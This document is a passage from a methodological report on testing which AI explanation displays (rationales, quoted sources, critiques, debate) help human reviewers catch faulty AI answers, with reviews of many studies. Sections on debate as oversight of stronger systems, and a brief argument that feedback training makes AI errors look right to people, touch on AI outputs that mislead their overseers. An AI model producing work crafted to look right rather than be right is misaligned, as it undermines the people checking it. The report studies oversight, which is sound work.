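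### Why opinions and substitute tasks can mislead

Asking reviewers which explanation they prefer would take much less work than scoring their verdicts. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this shortcut in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They also tested a second shortcut, the proxy task, in which people predict what the AI will decide without making a decision themselves. The study predates today's language models and used a simulated AI, but its design shows how both shortcuts can fail.

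Participants saw photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The simulated AI was right three quarters of the time. It explained its answers with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either type of explanation, and 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar meals.

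In the actual task, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's recommendation on the screen. The 65 participants who saw both kinds of explanation had the opposite preference, with 63% choosing the ingredient lists. They also trusted the AI more with the lists. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time when shown similar meals and 48% when shown ingredient lists. The explanation most of them preferred therefore raised overreliance, as this report defines it, from 37% to 52%.

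Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention explains the difference. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but they can skip it when making a decision. The researchers also had 11 people do the actual task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as the proxy group had. Having to talk may have made them study the explanations more closely. The group was tiny and mostly graduate students, so this is only a hint, but it is a reason not to choose an explanation based on a few observed sessions.

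Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations, so the popular choice was worse only when the AI was wrong. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

Later studies support the warning but don't show that it always holds. The fraud analysts became more confident with explanations, but their decisions got no better. Marusich and colleagues describe earlier work in which written explanations greatly improved people's understanding of a model's reasoning but did not change how often they agreed with the model, as one would expect if proxy tasks and decisions measure different things.

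In the first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual puzzles in three steps: alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation of that answer. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when students saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer and rose only after the explanation, when accuracy had stopped improving.

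Their experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, had a different result. Eighty students each answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six of them. Those who read the language model's own explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer, 55.5% with an explanation by a human expert and 47.0% with the model's probabilities for each option. The group that read the model's explanation also recovered from the AI's errors most often and gave the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, so on this task choosing by questionnaire would have led to the same choice as measuring accuracy.

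With 20 students per arm and only ten questions, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap in accuracy is large. The contrast may arise because a written argument can lay out the logic of a written question, while readers must translate the argument into shapes to use it on a visual puzzle. Cohen and colleagues mention this possibility, but they can't isolate the cause because they also used different models and explanations in the two tasks. A team therefore can't know in advance whether ratings will track performance on its own task. Ratings still belong among the secondary outcomes, since reviewers may ignore or resent a display they dislike.

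### What reviewers need to know

All these measures treat accepting a faulty answer as a mistake. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call a choice an error only if the participant had enough information to work out the best choice. Taking an umbrella because rain is likely is a reasonable decision even if the day stays dry. The fair standard is the best decision given what the person knew, and it is defined only if the experiment specifies the whole decision problem.

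In the example, researchers giving reviewers a full specification would tell them that an answer is either correct or faulty, that they can accept or reject it, and how common faults are. They would also explain the scoring rule, which sets the reward or penalty for accepting or rejecting a correct or faulty answer. Finally, they would give reviewers some basis for judging what the answer and its explanation reveal, such as practice on examples with known results.

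The scoring rule can change whether a reviewer should accept an answer. Suppose a reviewer thinks an answer has a 15% chance of being faulty. If accepting a faulty answer and rejecting a good one carry the same penalty, the reviewer should accept it. If the penalties are 10 for accepting a faulty answer and 1 for rejecting a good one, accepting has an expected penalty of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 and rejecting has one of 0.85, so the reviewer should reject it. With these penalties, the reviewer should reject any answer whose chance of being faulty is above 1 in 11. If a company doesn't tell reviewers the penalties, it can't blame them for accepting answers they thought were probably right.

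Few studies meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition to identify the best choice. In 25 of the 39, the researchers scored the results by a different rule from the one that set participants' pay. Fourteen paid everyone the same amount.

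Hullman and colleagues defend fully specified tasks against the objection that they are artificial because real reviewers rarely know fault rates or exact costs. They argue that people in an experiment don't have their usual goals anyway, so a vague goal only makes each participant guess a different one. They also accept that a randomised experiment with a vague decision problem can show that one condition raised accuracy, but not that people in the other condition decided badly.

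This concession may not be enough for the company, even though it only wants to pick a display, because reviewers who have to guess the stakes may infer them from the display. They may take a critique as a sign that faults matter and a confident rationale as a sign that faults are rare. Part of the critique's advantage could then come from information that could be given to reviewers in every arm by adding one sentence to the instructions.

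Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of what would happen if all reviewers knew the stakes and acted on them. The threshold with the lowest cost is:

best c = ln[(1 − p) × R ÷ (p × M)] ÷ d′

With a 10% fault rate and costs of 10 and 1, the best threshold is ln(0.9) ÷ d′, or about −0.07 for quoted sources and −0.08 for the critique. The observed values, 0.55 and 0.33, are well above that, so reviewers in both arms accept too readily. If they moved to the best threshold with the same sensitivity, the cost per answer would fall to about 0.44 with quoted sources and 0.48 with the critique, making quoted sources the better display. The critique's narrow lead in the original results comes from making reviewers more willing to reject, which clearer instructions could also do.

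In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar separation for studies in which people choose between their own answer and the AI's. They compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divide the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. Telling people how accurate the AI is might reduce reliance loss, but it won't help them recognise which of its answers are wrong. The framework also sets a minimum standard, which is the result of always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better on average. The comparable standard for the company is the 0.900 per answer it would pay for rejecting everything, and all four arms did better than that.

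The instructions must also match the test set. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers often told participants how accurate a model was on other data, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. The company should tell its reviewers that a third of the test answers are faulty, even though the rate in real work is 10%. At the test's higher fault rate, a penalty ratio of 10 to 1 would make reviewers far more suspicious than they should be in real work. The company can correct for this by deducting 20 points for each faulty answer accepted and 9 for each correct answer rejected. Because the test has twice as many correct answers as faulty ones, these penalties weight overreliance and underreliance 10 to 9, as the cost measure does at the real fault rate. Reviewers' points and the company's primary outcome then rank the arms the same way.

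### Secondary outcomes and limits on harm

The invented results could justify three different choices. Quoted sources do best on test-set accuracy, the rationale ties with them on accuracy at the real fault rate, and the critique does best on cost. A manager who saw the results first could pick the measure that supported the display they already preferred, perhaps without noticing. The company should therefore write down its primary outcome before the experiment, along with the fault rate and costs used to calculate it. It should also specify a range of other plausible values for these inputs and report how the ranking changes across that range.

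The secondary outcomes belong in the same document. For the company, these would be the two error rates, d′ and c, review time, calibration and the reviewers' ratings. They help explain the primary result, but a display that failed on cost should not be judged better because it scored well on one of them. Marusich and colleagues, for example, registered their hypotheses about accuracy, reliance and confidence in advance and reported their findings on response times and wrong predictions under a separate heading as exploratory.

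Some harms need a separate limit because an average can hide them. The company might reject any display that raises overreliance by more than 2 percentage points over the control, whatever its other merits. It would then reject the rationale, which raises overreliance by 6 points. If some faulty answers could injure someone, such as a wrong dose of a medicine, the company might set a stricter limit for those answers alone. The test set would need enough of them to check whether a display stays within that limit.

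Limits can also come from the people who deal with the consequences. Suppose the queue receives 1,000 answers a day, of which 900 are correct. With the critique, reviewers would reject 144 correct answers and 63 faulty ones, leaving employees 207 to rewrite, compared with 153 in the control and 147 with quoted sources. If employees can rewrite only 200 answers a day, the critique would create a backlog that grows every day, even though it has the lowest cost per answer.

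## Choosing the explanations and the controls

The company compares each display with the bare answer, so a lower cost per answer will mean adding the explanation helped. It could use two other controls to answer different questions. In a no-AI control, people do the task without the model. In a placebo control, they see the answer beside an uninformative explanation, like those in the second fraud study.

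### What each control measures

An experiment with all three controls can split the total benefit of an explained answer into parts.

| Difference between average results | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Answer only − no AI | The value of the AI's answer |
| Placebo − answer only | The effect of having extra material to look at |
| Explanation − placebo | The effect of what the explanation contains |
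| Sum: explanation − no AI | The value of the AI and its explanation together |

Without a control group that sees the AI's answer but no explanation, researchers can credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the answer. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues show how easily this could happen in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020). They had 300 people read 50 short descriptions each and judge either whether a person had a high income or whether a defendant had reoffended. Some saw only the description, some also saw a classifier's prediction, and some saw the description, the prediction and a simple rule that explained the prediction.

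On the income task, people with the prediction and the rule were significantly more accurate than people with neither. But people with the prediction alone also beat those with neither, and adding the rule did not significantly improve accuracy further (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, the three groups did not differ significantly. Alufaisan and colleagues note that without the prediction-only group, they could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explanations improve decisions. They also say their study was large enough to find a meaningful effect. But with 50 people per group, it could easily have missed a gain of 2 or 3 percentage points.

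A placebo controls for another possibility, that people pay more attention when there is more on the screen, regardless of what it shows. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this in experiments with 1,150 people. Participants studied photographs with an image classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for new photographs. While studying, some also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the classifier. The placebo group saw maps of the visually conspicuous areas in the photographs, produced without using the classifier.

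Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had trained without any maps. The placebo, a map that ignored the classifier, scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on three sets of images, so an extra picture did not help by itself. On photographs of huskies and wolves, the six real methods scored between 1.06 and 1.34, and extra attention is unlikely to explain the best of those scores. On photographs of two kinds of fox, the real methods scored between 0.90 and 1.00, about the same as the placebo. The researchers conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but differences this small, in groups of about 30, only weakly support that. Their participants also did a proxy task, so the study is more useful as a model of how to build a placebo than as evidence about reviewers.

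A placebo explanation can itself change how reviewers behave. The fraud analysts noticed that theirs were useless, and reviewers who notice this may stop reading the explanations or start to distrust the system. They are less likely to notice a placebo that restates the question and answer than one with random content. For the Suez question, a placebo rationale might read: "The question asks when the canal opened. The canal opened in the year given, which is 1871."

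Not every experiment needs all three controls. The no-AI control matters when somebody still has to decide whether to use the AI, or when people might do better alone, as the analysts did in the first fraud study. The company can leave it out because its reviewers would have nothing to accept or reject without an answer, and because it can already estimate the cost of working without the model. Sending every question to an employee costs 0.900 per answer, the same as rejecting every answer. This estimate assumes that employees make no mistakes. If the company doubted that, it would need an arm in which people answer the questions unaided.

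The experiment should almost always include the answer-only control. A team might drop it if a law or a contract forbids showing an answer without an explanation. The experiment could then show which of two explanations is better, but not whether both make reviewers perform worse than they would with the answer alone.

The team can leave out the placebo if it only wants to choose a display. If quoted sources lower the company's costs, the saving is the same whether reviewers learn from the quotations or just slow down when they see them. Adding the placebo as a fifth arm would also cut the judgements in each arm from 480 to 384, and the judgements of faulty answers from 160 to 128.

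A placebo is worth including when an explanation is expensive and something cheaper might work as well. This could be true of the critique, which requires a second call to the model and may work partly by making reviewers suspicious. A suitable placebo would be the warning "This answer may contain a mistake" beside every answer. If the warning alone reduced the cost per answer from 0.757 to 0.600, it would account for 0.157 of the 0.243 that the critique saves, and the company might prefer the warning.

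### Changing only the explanation

A fair comparison between explanations uses the same answers in every arm. The company asks the model each of its 120 questions once and stores the answers. It then has the model write a rationale and a critique for each stored answer, and retrieves a quotation, so that all 360 explanations exist before the first reviewer starts. If it asked for a new answer along with each explanation, the model might answer the same question with 1871 in one arm and 1869 in another. The arms would have different fault rates, and the company could not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the answers.

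A drawback of freezing is that a rationale written for a stored answer is a justification after the fact, while in live use the model may work through the steps before answering. The model may also correct the mistake halfway through and write that the canal opened in 1869. The company needs a rule for such cases before it sees any results. A sensible rule is to keep the text if the live system would also show it, and otherwise to generate a new rationale.

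Displayed confidence should also match across arms. If only the rationale arm says that the model is 92% sure, the experiment tests the rationale and the number together. The company can show the number in every arm or in none. It should also check the wording for differences in confidence, since words like "clearly" and "without doubt" express it too. Jain and colleagues' fuller display combined evidence with the model's verdicts and confidence, so its poor later results can't be attributed to any one component.

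Length, layout and delay also affect reviewers. Explanations can appear in the same place and typeface, and because they already exist, the software can show them all immediately. The company should make their length and delay as similar as it can if it wants to learn which kind of content helps most, but keep any differences that will exist in live use if it wants to learn which display to deploy.

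Each explanation should keep the length and delay it would have in real use. Padding a short quotation to the length of a rationale would create a display that nobody would use, and cutting the rationale to two sentences might remove the step that a reviewer needs to check. If a live critique takes six seconds to arrive because a second model has to read the answer first, some reviewers will decide before they see it, so a test that shows it instantly would make it look more useful than it is. Researchers should remove delays that exist only in the test software and extra length caused by a careless prompt. If a long explanation performs best, a follow-up can compare it with a shorter version of the same kind.

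### Three formats for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the answers are not frozen. In the experiment, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, typing the diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which was already an old model when the experiment ran in late 2025.

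The standard output gave one diagnosis with a very brief rationale or none, so it was almost an answer-only control. The differential output listed five possible diagnoses, the most likely first, with a short justification for each. The step-by-step output presented a series of reasoning steps that led to a single diagnosis.

| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Average length | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) |
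|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| Standard | 24 | 15 of 20 | 63 words | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential | 30 | 13 of 20 (16 counting all five) | 209 words | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step | 23 | 16 of 20 | 189 words | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists were 7.2 points more accurate with the step-by-step output than with the standard one, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2. But the step-by-step prompt also led GPT-4 to one more correct diagnosis in 20, so a radiologist who copied every diagnosis without reading further would have scored 5 points higher. The better diagnoses probably contributed less than 5 points, because radiologists did not follow all of them and could solve some cases themselves.

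The 7.2 points estimate the effect of switching GPT-4 from one prompt to the other, including the effect of the change in its diagnoses. This estimate would be useful to a hospital choosing between the two prompts, but it does not show how much radiologists gained from reading the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues ran a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis by the radiologist were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step output as with the standard one (P = 0.016). At that ratio, someone who would be right 70% of the time with the standard output would be right about 79% of the time with the step-by-step output. The regression uses all 20 cases, but it relies on assumptions. Such an adjustment normally assumes that the format multiplies the odds by the same amount whether GPT-4 is right or wrong. It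 also treats cases that GPT-4 solved with only one prompt as comparable to cases that it solved with every prompt, though the cases solved with only one are probably harder.

The researchers also ran an analysis that avoids these assumptions, using only the cases where the diagnosis and the explanation were both correct in all three formats or both incorrect in all three. The reported percentages and group sizes imply that 8 of the 20 cases remained. On these, radiologists were right 77.6% of the time without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 94.0% with the step-by-step output and 95.8% with the differential one. The step-by-step output's lead over the standard one shrank to 4.4 points and was not significant, and the differential output moved from last among the formats to first.

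The restriction makes the formats equal in correctness but discards more than half of the data. It also removes the cases where the formats led GPT-4 to different results, and Spitzer and colleagues point out that its support made a larger difference in those cases. With accuracy this high, GPT-4 was probably right on nearly all of the remaining cases, so they leave little room for improvement and are a poor test of whether an explanation helps radiologists catch a mistake. The result is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning had no effect, and the 7.2 points are also weak evidence that it had one.

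Spitzer and colleagues believe that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust GPT-4. Their figures partly support this. Radiologists followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses with the step-by-step output, compared with 63% to 80% with the differential output, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. But they followed only 25% to 31% with the standard output, so the reasoning had no apparent advantage over a bare or nearly bare diagnosis in helping them reject wrong answers. Even this comparison is uncertain, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format.

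The team also adjusted for the length of the outputs and the time that radiologists took, but adjusting for length can't replace using outputs of equal length. The standard outputs averaged 63 words (standard deviation 12.5) and the step-by-step ones averaged 189 (standard deviation 26), so hardly any texts in the two groups could have been similar in length. The adjustment therefore relies on extrapolating how a standard output of 189 words would have performed. Adjusting for time is also risky, because if an explanation works by making people think for longer, the adjustment removes part of its effect.

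A cleaner experiment would store one set of diagnoses and show them with and without step-by-step reasoning. The team could then measure how often each prompt leads the model to the right diagnosis in a separate test without radiologists, and combine the two results.

The company can do this with its cost formula. Suppose that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowers the real fault rate from 10% to 8%, and that reviewers' error rates stay the same. Showing the rationale would then cost 0.08 × 10 × 0.70 + 0.92 × 1 × 0.07 = 0.624 per answer, compared with 0.757 for the control. Asking for the reasoning but hiding it from reviewers would cost 0.08 × 10 × 0.64 + 0.92 × 1 × 0.13 = 0.632. Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from better answers, not from showing reviewers the rationale.

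### Arguments for, against and on both sides

A debate includes both the case for an answer, as in a rationale, and the case against it, as in a critique. Usually two copies of a model argue for opposing answers while a person judges. AI safety researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They often compare it with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer the experimenters assign, whether right or wrong.

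*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment with human judges. Its 507 participants each judged one pair of statements about a little-known development in science or technology. They chose a statement, read arguments by the language model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each, and the researchers told them to keep to one line of argument because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position.

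Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those given consultancy. These changes compare each group with its own starting point, so they aren't clear evidence that debate works better than consultancy. After reading, the two groups were 9 points apart. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. The debate group also happened to start below 50%, which gave it more room to rise.

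Two other groups in the experiment read debates and then discussed them. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points before the discussion, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. All three groups improved, so debate probably helps on these questions, but the headline gain of 16 points is the largest of the three.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that debate led to higher accuracy and better-calibrated confidence than consultancy, on claims about COVID-19. The judges held either mainstream or sceptical views on the subject, and those with mainstream views benefited most.

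Consultancy is a harsher condition than the company's rationale arm. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the consultant argued for each statement in separate runs, so it defended a false one half the time. A rationale defends the model's own answer, which is wrong only 10% of the time in the company's queue. One-sided persuasion does much more damage when 50% of the defended answers are wrong than when 10% are, so debate's advantage over consultancy may overstate its advantage over a rationale.

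*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the company's situation. Its 192 participants each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. All could question an older OpenAI model freely, and half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. The model's own answer was right on three of the four questions, and participants knew that it was right most of the time.

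People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. The model alone was right 75% of the time. The arguments made people move less towards the model's answer, and in an exploratory analysis, people who read them were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. However, a planned test found no significant effect on how well people distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones. This pattern resembles the change in threshold that the critique produces in the company's results. People who read both arguments also gave worse probability estimates, with an average Brier score of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others.

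These experiments tested debates or paired arguments, so they are only indirect evidence about a critique on its own. With a critique, the company must also decide whether the critic has to attack every answer, a choice that a debate avoids. If the critic must always attack, reviewers learn nothing from the existence of a critique and have to judge its quality. If the critic may report that it found no fault, that report serves as a second opinion in favour of the answer, and reviewers may accept a fault that both models missed.

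The company lets its critic report that it found no fault, because the live system would work that way. Reviewers in the critique arm therefore see both a verdict and the reasons for it. To separate the effects of the two, the company would need another arm that shows only the verdict, such as "A second model doubts this answer". If reviewers did as well with the verdict alone as with the full critique, they could skip the reasons and save reading time.

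### Cutting a long list

Three kinds of explanation, each in two lengths and two layouts, make 12 candidate displays, or 13 arms with the control. The company's 1,920 judgements would give each arm about 148, only 49 of them on faulty answers, so the company has to discard most of the candidates before the main experiment.

The company can rule out some displays without using reviewers. It can measure how often its search finds a passage relevant to the answer, and how often the critic flags correct answers or fails to flag faulty ones. It can also drop any display that would be too slow or expensive to run.

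Asking a few people to think aloud can reveal how they misread the explanations, so a designer can fix the problems before the main experiment. In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 20 students predicted a classifier's output from five features of each case, and the researchers noted how they used the feature scores. Some looked only at which feature had the highest importance and ignored that feature's value, which is a mistake because the same feature can count for or against a prediction. One stopped using the scores because they seemed to make no sense. However, a group this small can't rank the displays, and talking may change how people use them, as it seems to have done in Buçinca and colleagues' study of meals.

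Bin Rawshan and colleagues went on to build simulated users, computer programs that stand in for participants. They collected answers from 335 people and fitted a model of memory and reasoning to each person. In this model, a virtual participant compares a new case with remembered ones:

weight of a remembered case = e^(−α × d) ÷ √t

Here d is the distance between the two cases' features, t is the time since the participant saw the remembered case, and α is how sharply the participant distinguishes between cases. A case seen four times as long ago counts half as much, and cases that have faded from memory don't count at all. In the simplest strategy, the chance that the participant predicts a label is that label's share of the total weight. Other strategies focus on the features with the highest scores, or add up the scores for and against each label.

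The virtual participants' average results had a correlation of 0.988 with those of real people. But the researchers had fitted the model to the same people, so this doesn't show that it can predict how people will respond to a new display. They then ran the model with different numbers of features and training examples and different explanation methods. Input gradients did worst, which would be a reason to leave that method out of a study with people. The researchers present these results as hypotheses and say that firm conclusions need real users. The model predicts how well people anticipate an AI's output, which is a proxy task. It does not cover whether a reviewer trusts the AI, and it would have to be extended to handle written explanations.

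A language model may be a poor substitute for human reviewers when a team is screening written explanations. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges as well as to people. After reading the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which was not a significant change, while GPT-5.2's rose significantly from 85% to 90%. A team's choice of model could therefore have determined whether it kept or discarded debate. Both models also started near 85% on questions where people were right only about half the time, so they were poor stand-ins for people who did not know the answer. Instructing Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic did not solve this, because its accuracy then started at 13% and fell to 8% after the debate.

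The size of an effect can depend on which model simulates the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used only AI judges and found that moving from consultancy to debate cut errors by 7.4 points with one judge model and by 1.2 points with another. The second model left 92% of its verdicts unchanged.

Simulation is therefore safer for finding bad candidates than for choosing a winner. The company can drop a display that fails with several different simulated reviewers, especially if someone can see why it fails. It should still try one or two of the rejected displays on people to check whether the screening works. The company can't learn from simulation how many human reviewers will read an explanation, how long they will take, or whether they will still read the explanations after the thirtieth answer.

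A pilot with real reviewers can test these things, but it can't separate close candidates. With 20 judgements of faulty answers per display, an overreliance rate of 40% has a standard error of 11 points, even if every judgement is independent. The gap between 43% with quoted sources and 37% with the critique would be too small to detect. The company should use the pilot to remove only displays that fail badly or that reviewers ignore. The remaining displays may have passed partly by luck, so the company should exclude the pilot judgements from the main results and use new answers and new reviewers for the main experiment.

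## Selecting the outputs and the reviewers

In the main experiment, the company's 120 answers are a sample of all the answers the model will send to the queue, and its 48 reviewers are a sample of everyone who will check them. Having many of one can't make up for a poor sample of the other, as the sleep study showed with its single recording per display.

### Establishing the truth

The company draws 400 answers at random from recent questions that its reviewers haven't handled. Two checkers look up each question in reference works and write down the right answer before they see the model's. They never see the rationales, quotations or critiques. If a rationale persuaded a checker that the Suez Canal opened in 1871 instead of 1869, the company would record the wrong answer as correct, and reviewers fooled by the same rationale would get credit for accepting it.

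The checkers also need a written definition of a fault. An answer might give the right year for the canal but wrongly add that a British firm built it. The company has to decide in advance whether a slip like that makes the whole answer faulty.

Even careful checkers will disagree. Suppose each marks 40 of the 400 answers as faulty, and their verdicts match on 384. That is 96% agreement, but two people who each marked 40 answers at random would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

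kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, agreement corrected for chance is (0.96 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third expert then settles the 16 disputed answers. If this expert finds a fault in eight of them, the company has 40 faulty answers and 360 correct ones.

Some disputes have no clear resolution, for example when reputable sources give different dates. Dropping those answers would make the test easier than the real queue. The company can instead keep them with the third expert's label, then repeat the analysis once without them and once with the opposite label. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a check of this kind. Experts reviewed an AI system's judgements of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors, and their ability to detect the errors held up under five ways of deciding which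 answers were correct.

Labelling mistakes usually make differences between arms look smaller. Suppose 4 of the 40 answers labelled faulty are in fact correct. Reviewers would accept most of those four in any arm, so measured overreliance would rise from 64% to about 66% in the control and from 43% to about 48% with quoted sources. The gap would shrink from 21 points to under 19.

### Why the test set has extra faults

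The company includes all 40 faulty answers in the test, along with 80 correct ones chosen at random. If it had taken 120 answers from the queue, only about 12 would have been faulty, giving each arm 48 judgements of faulty answers instead of 160.

Checking 400 answers to find 40 faults takes a lot of work. It takes less work to look among the answers on which the model has low confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 items on which it had low confidence. One form of assistance that showed people the model's outputs raised their accuracy on the 46 items the AI got right but gave no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong.

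A test set built only from low-confidence answers would leave out the model's confident mistakes, which may be the hardest for reviewers to catch. The company could search the low-confidence answers more heavily, but it should also check a random sample of the rest and record what share of each group it took, so that it can weight the groups properly in the results.

### Difficulty and type of fault

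Some faults are harder to notice than others. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects (faults with no obvious sign). Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of planted false positives but only 40% of planted false negatives.

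An explanation may help with one type of fault and not another. Suppose half of the company's faulty test answers are obviously wrong and half look plausible, but three quarters of the faults in the real queue look plausible. The overall rates in the invented results could then hide how differently the explanation affects each type.

| Arm | Obvious faults accepted | Plausible faults accepted | Overreliance in the test | Overreliance with the real mix |
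|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted sources | 30% | 56% | 43% | 49.5% |
| Critique | 10% | 64% | 37% | 50.5% |

The critique's 6-point lead would disappear. The company should therefore sort the answers into strata, or groups, by type of fault and by difficulty, and decide before the experiment how many to take from each. To rate difficulty, it can use how long the checkers took or the verdicts of pilot reviewers who saw no explanation. It should not use results from the main experiment, because the explanations affect them.

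Published studies rarely give enough detail to compare their cases. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found only one study that reported how clear-cut its cases were, even though people tend to rely on the AI most when the evidence is mixed. Two studies of the same explanation could therefore get different results because one used harder cases.

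### How the fault rate changes expectations

Reviewers who keep finding faults will probably become more suspicious than reviewers who rarely find one. Reweighting the results to the real fault rate can't correct for this, because it doesn't change the reviewers' verdicts.

Signal detection theory can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose reviewers tell good answers from bad ones as well in live work as in the experiment, but their threshold for rejecting, c, rises by 0.35. With quoted sources, they would catch 43% of faults instead of 57%, and wrongly reject 5% of correct answers instead of 10%. The expected loss per answer would be about 0.61, compared with the 0.52 that reweighting predicts. With the critique, it would rise from 0.51 to 0.59. The critique would still rank ahead of quoted sources, but the ranking might change if the threshold moved further in one arm than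 in the other.

The kind of fault may also affect expectations. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated an AI's performance at spotting people in images. Ratings averaged about 95 when it missed nobody, around 70 when it missed someone who was hard to see, and 56 when it missed someone who was easy to see. A test with obvious mistakes could therefore make reviewers more distrustful than a test with the same number of subtle ones, though these ratings don't measure how often people follow the AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes a more direct test. Its researchers predicted that people would use an AI less after seeing more errors, especially errors on easy tasks.

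Telling reviewers the test's true fault rate reduces the problem, but the answers they see may still influence them more than the rate they were told. To check, the company could give a separate group of reviewers a set in which only 10% of the answers are faulty. That group would see few faulty answers, but the company could still compare how often the two groups reject correct answers, since both sets contain many of them.

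### Natural and inserted faults

All 40 of the company's faults are natural, meaning the model made them. Researchers can also insert faults by altering correct outputs. They then know exactly where each fault is and can create as many as they need, including rare but dangerous kinds.

Inserted faults may differ from the ones reviewers will meet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that mistakes in AI-generated research will be harder to spot than human ones, partly because training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people. This is an argument about research rather than a measurement, but it gives a reason to doubt that faults invented by people are a fair substitute for faults that survived such training.

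Inserting faults can also favour one kind of explanation. Suppose the model correctly answers that the canal opened in 1869, and the search finds a sentence confirming it. If an experimenter then changes the answer to 1871, the quotation makes the mistake obvious. When the model makes the mistake itself, whatever misled it may also mislead the search, which then returns the sentence about *Aida*. For a fair test, the experimenter would have to regenerate every explanation from the altered answer, and even then the search might behave differently than it does with a natural mistake.

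*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) shows both the appeal and the limits of inserted faults. The experiment compared six formats for displaying a language model's reasoning. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, wrote all the texts, which answered arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and questions that required combining several facts.

The team used only the problems that the model solved in all six formats, 27 of 140 candidates, to keep differences in correctness from affecting the comparison. The researchers then inserted one error into each of 42 reasoning texts for nine of these problems. For the factual questions, they could do this cleanly in only two formats.

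Fifty people, recruited in university classes, finished the study in time. For the error-finding task, each person saw one problem in all six formats, with some versions sound and others flawed.

| Format | Voted most helpful | Flawed text noticed | Right step located | Sound text doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 50 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Step by step | 11 of 50 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
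| Most common result of five attempts | 0 of 50 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 of 50 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Ordered subproblems | 11 of 50 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| General template | 7 of 50 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

(The other five people saw no difference. "Noticed" and "doubted" include people who answered that they could not determine whether there was an error.)

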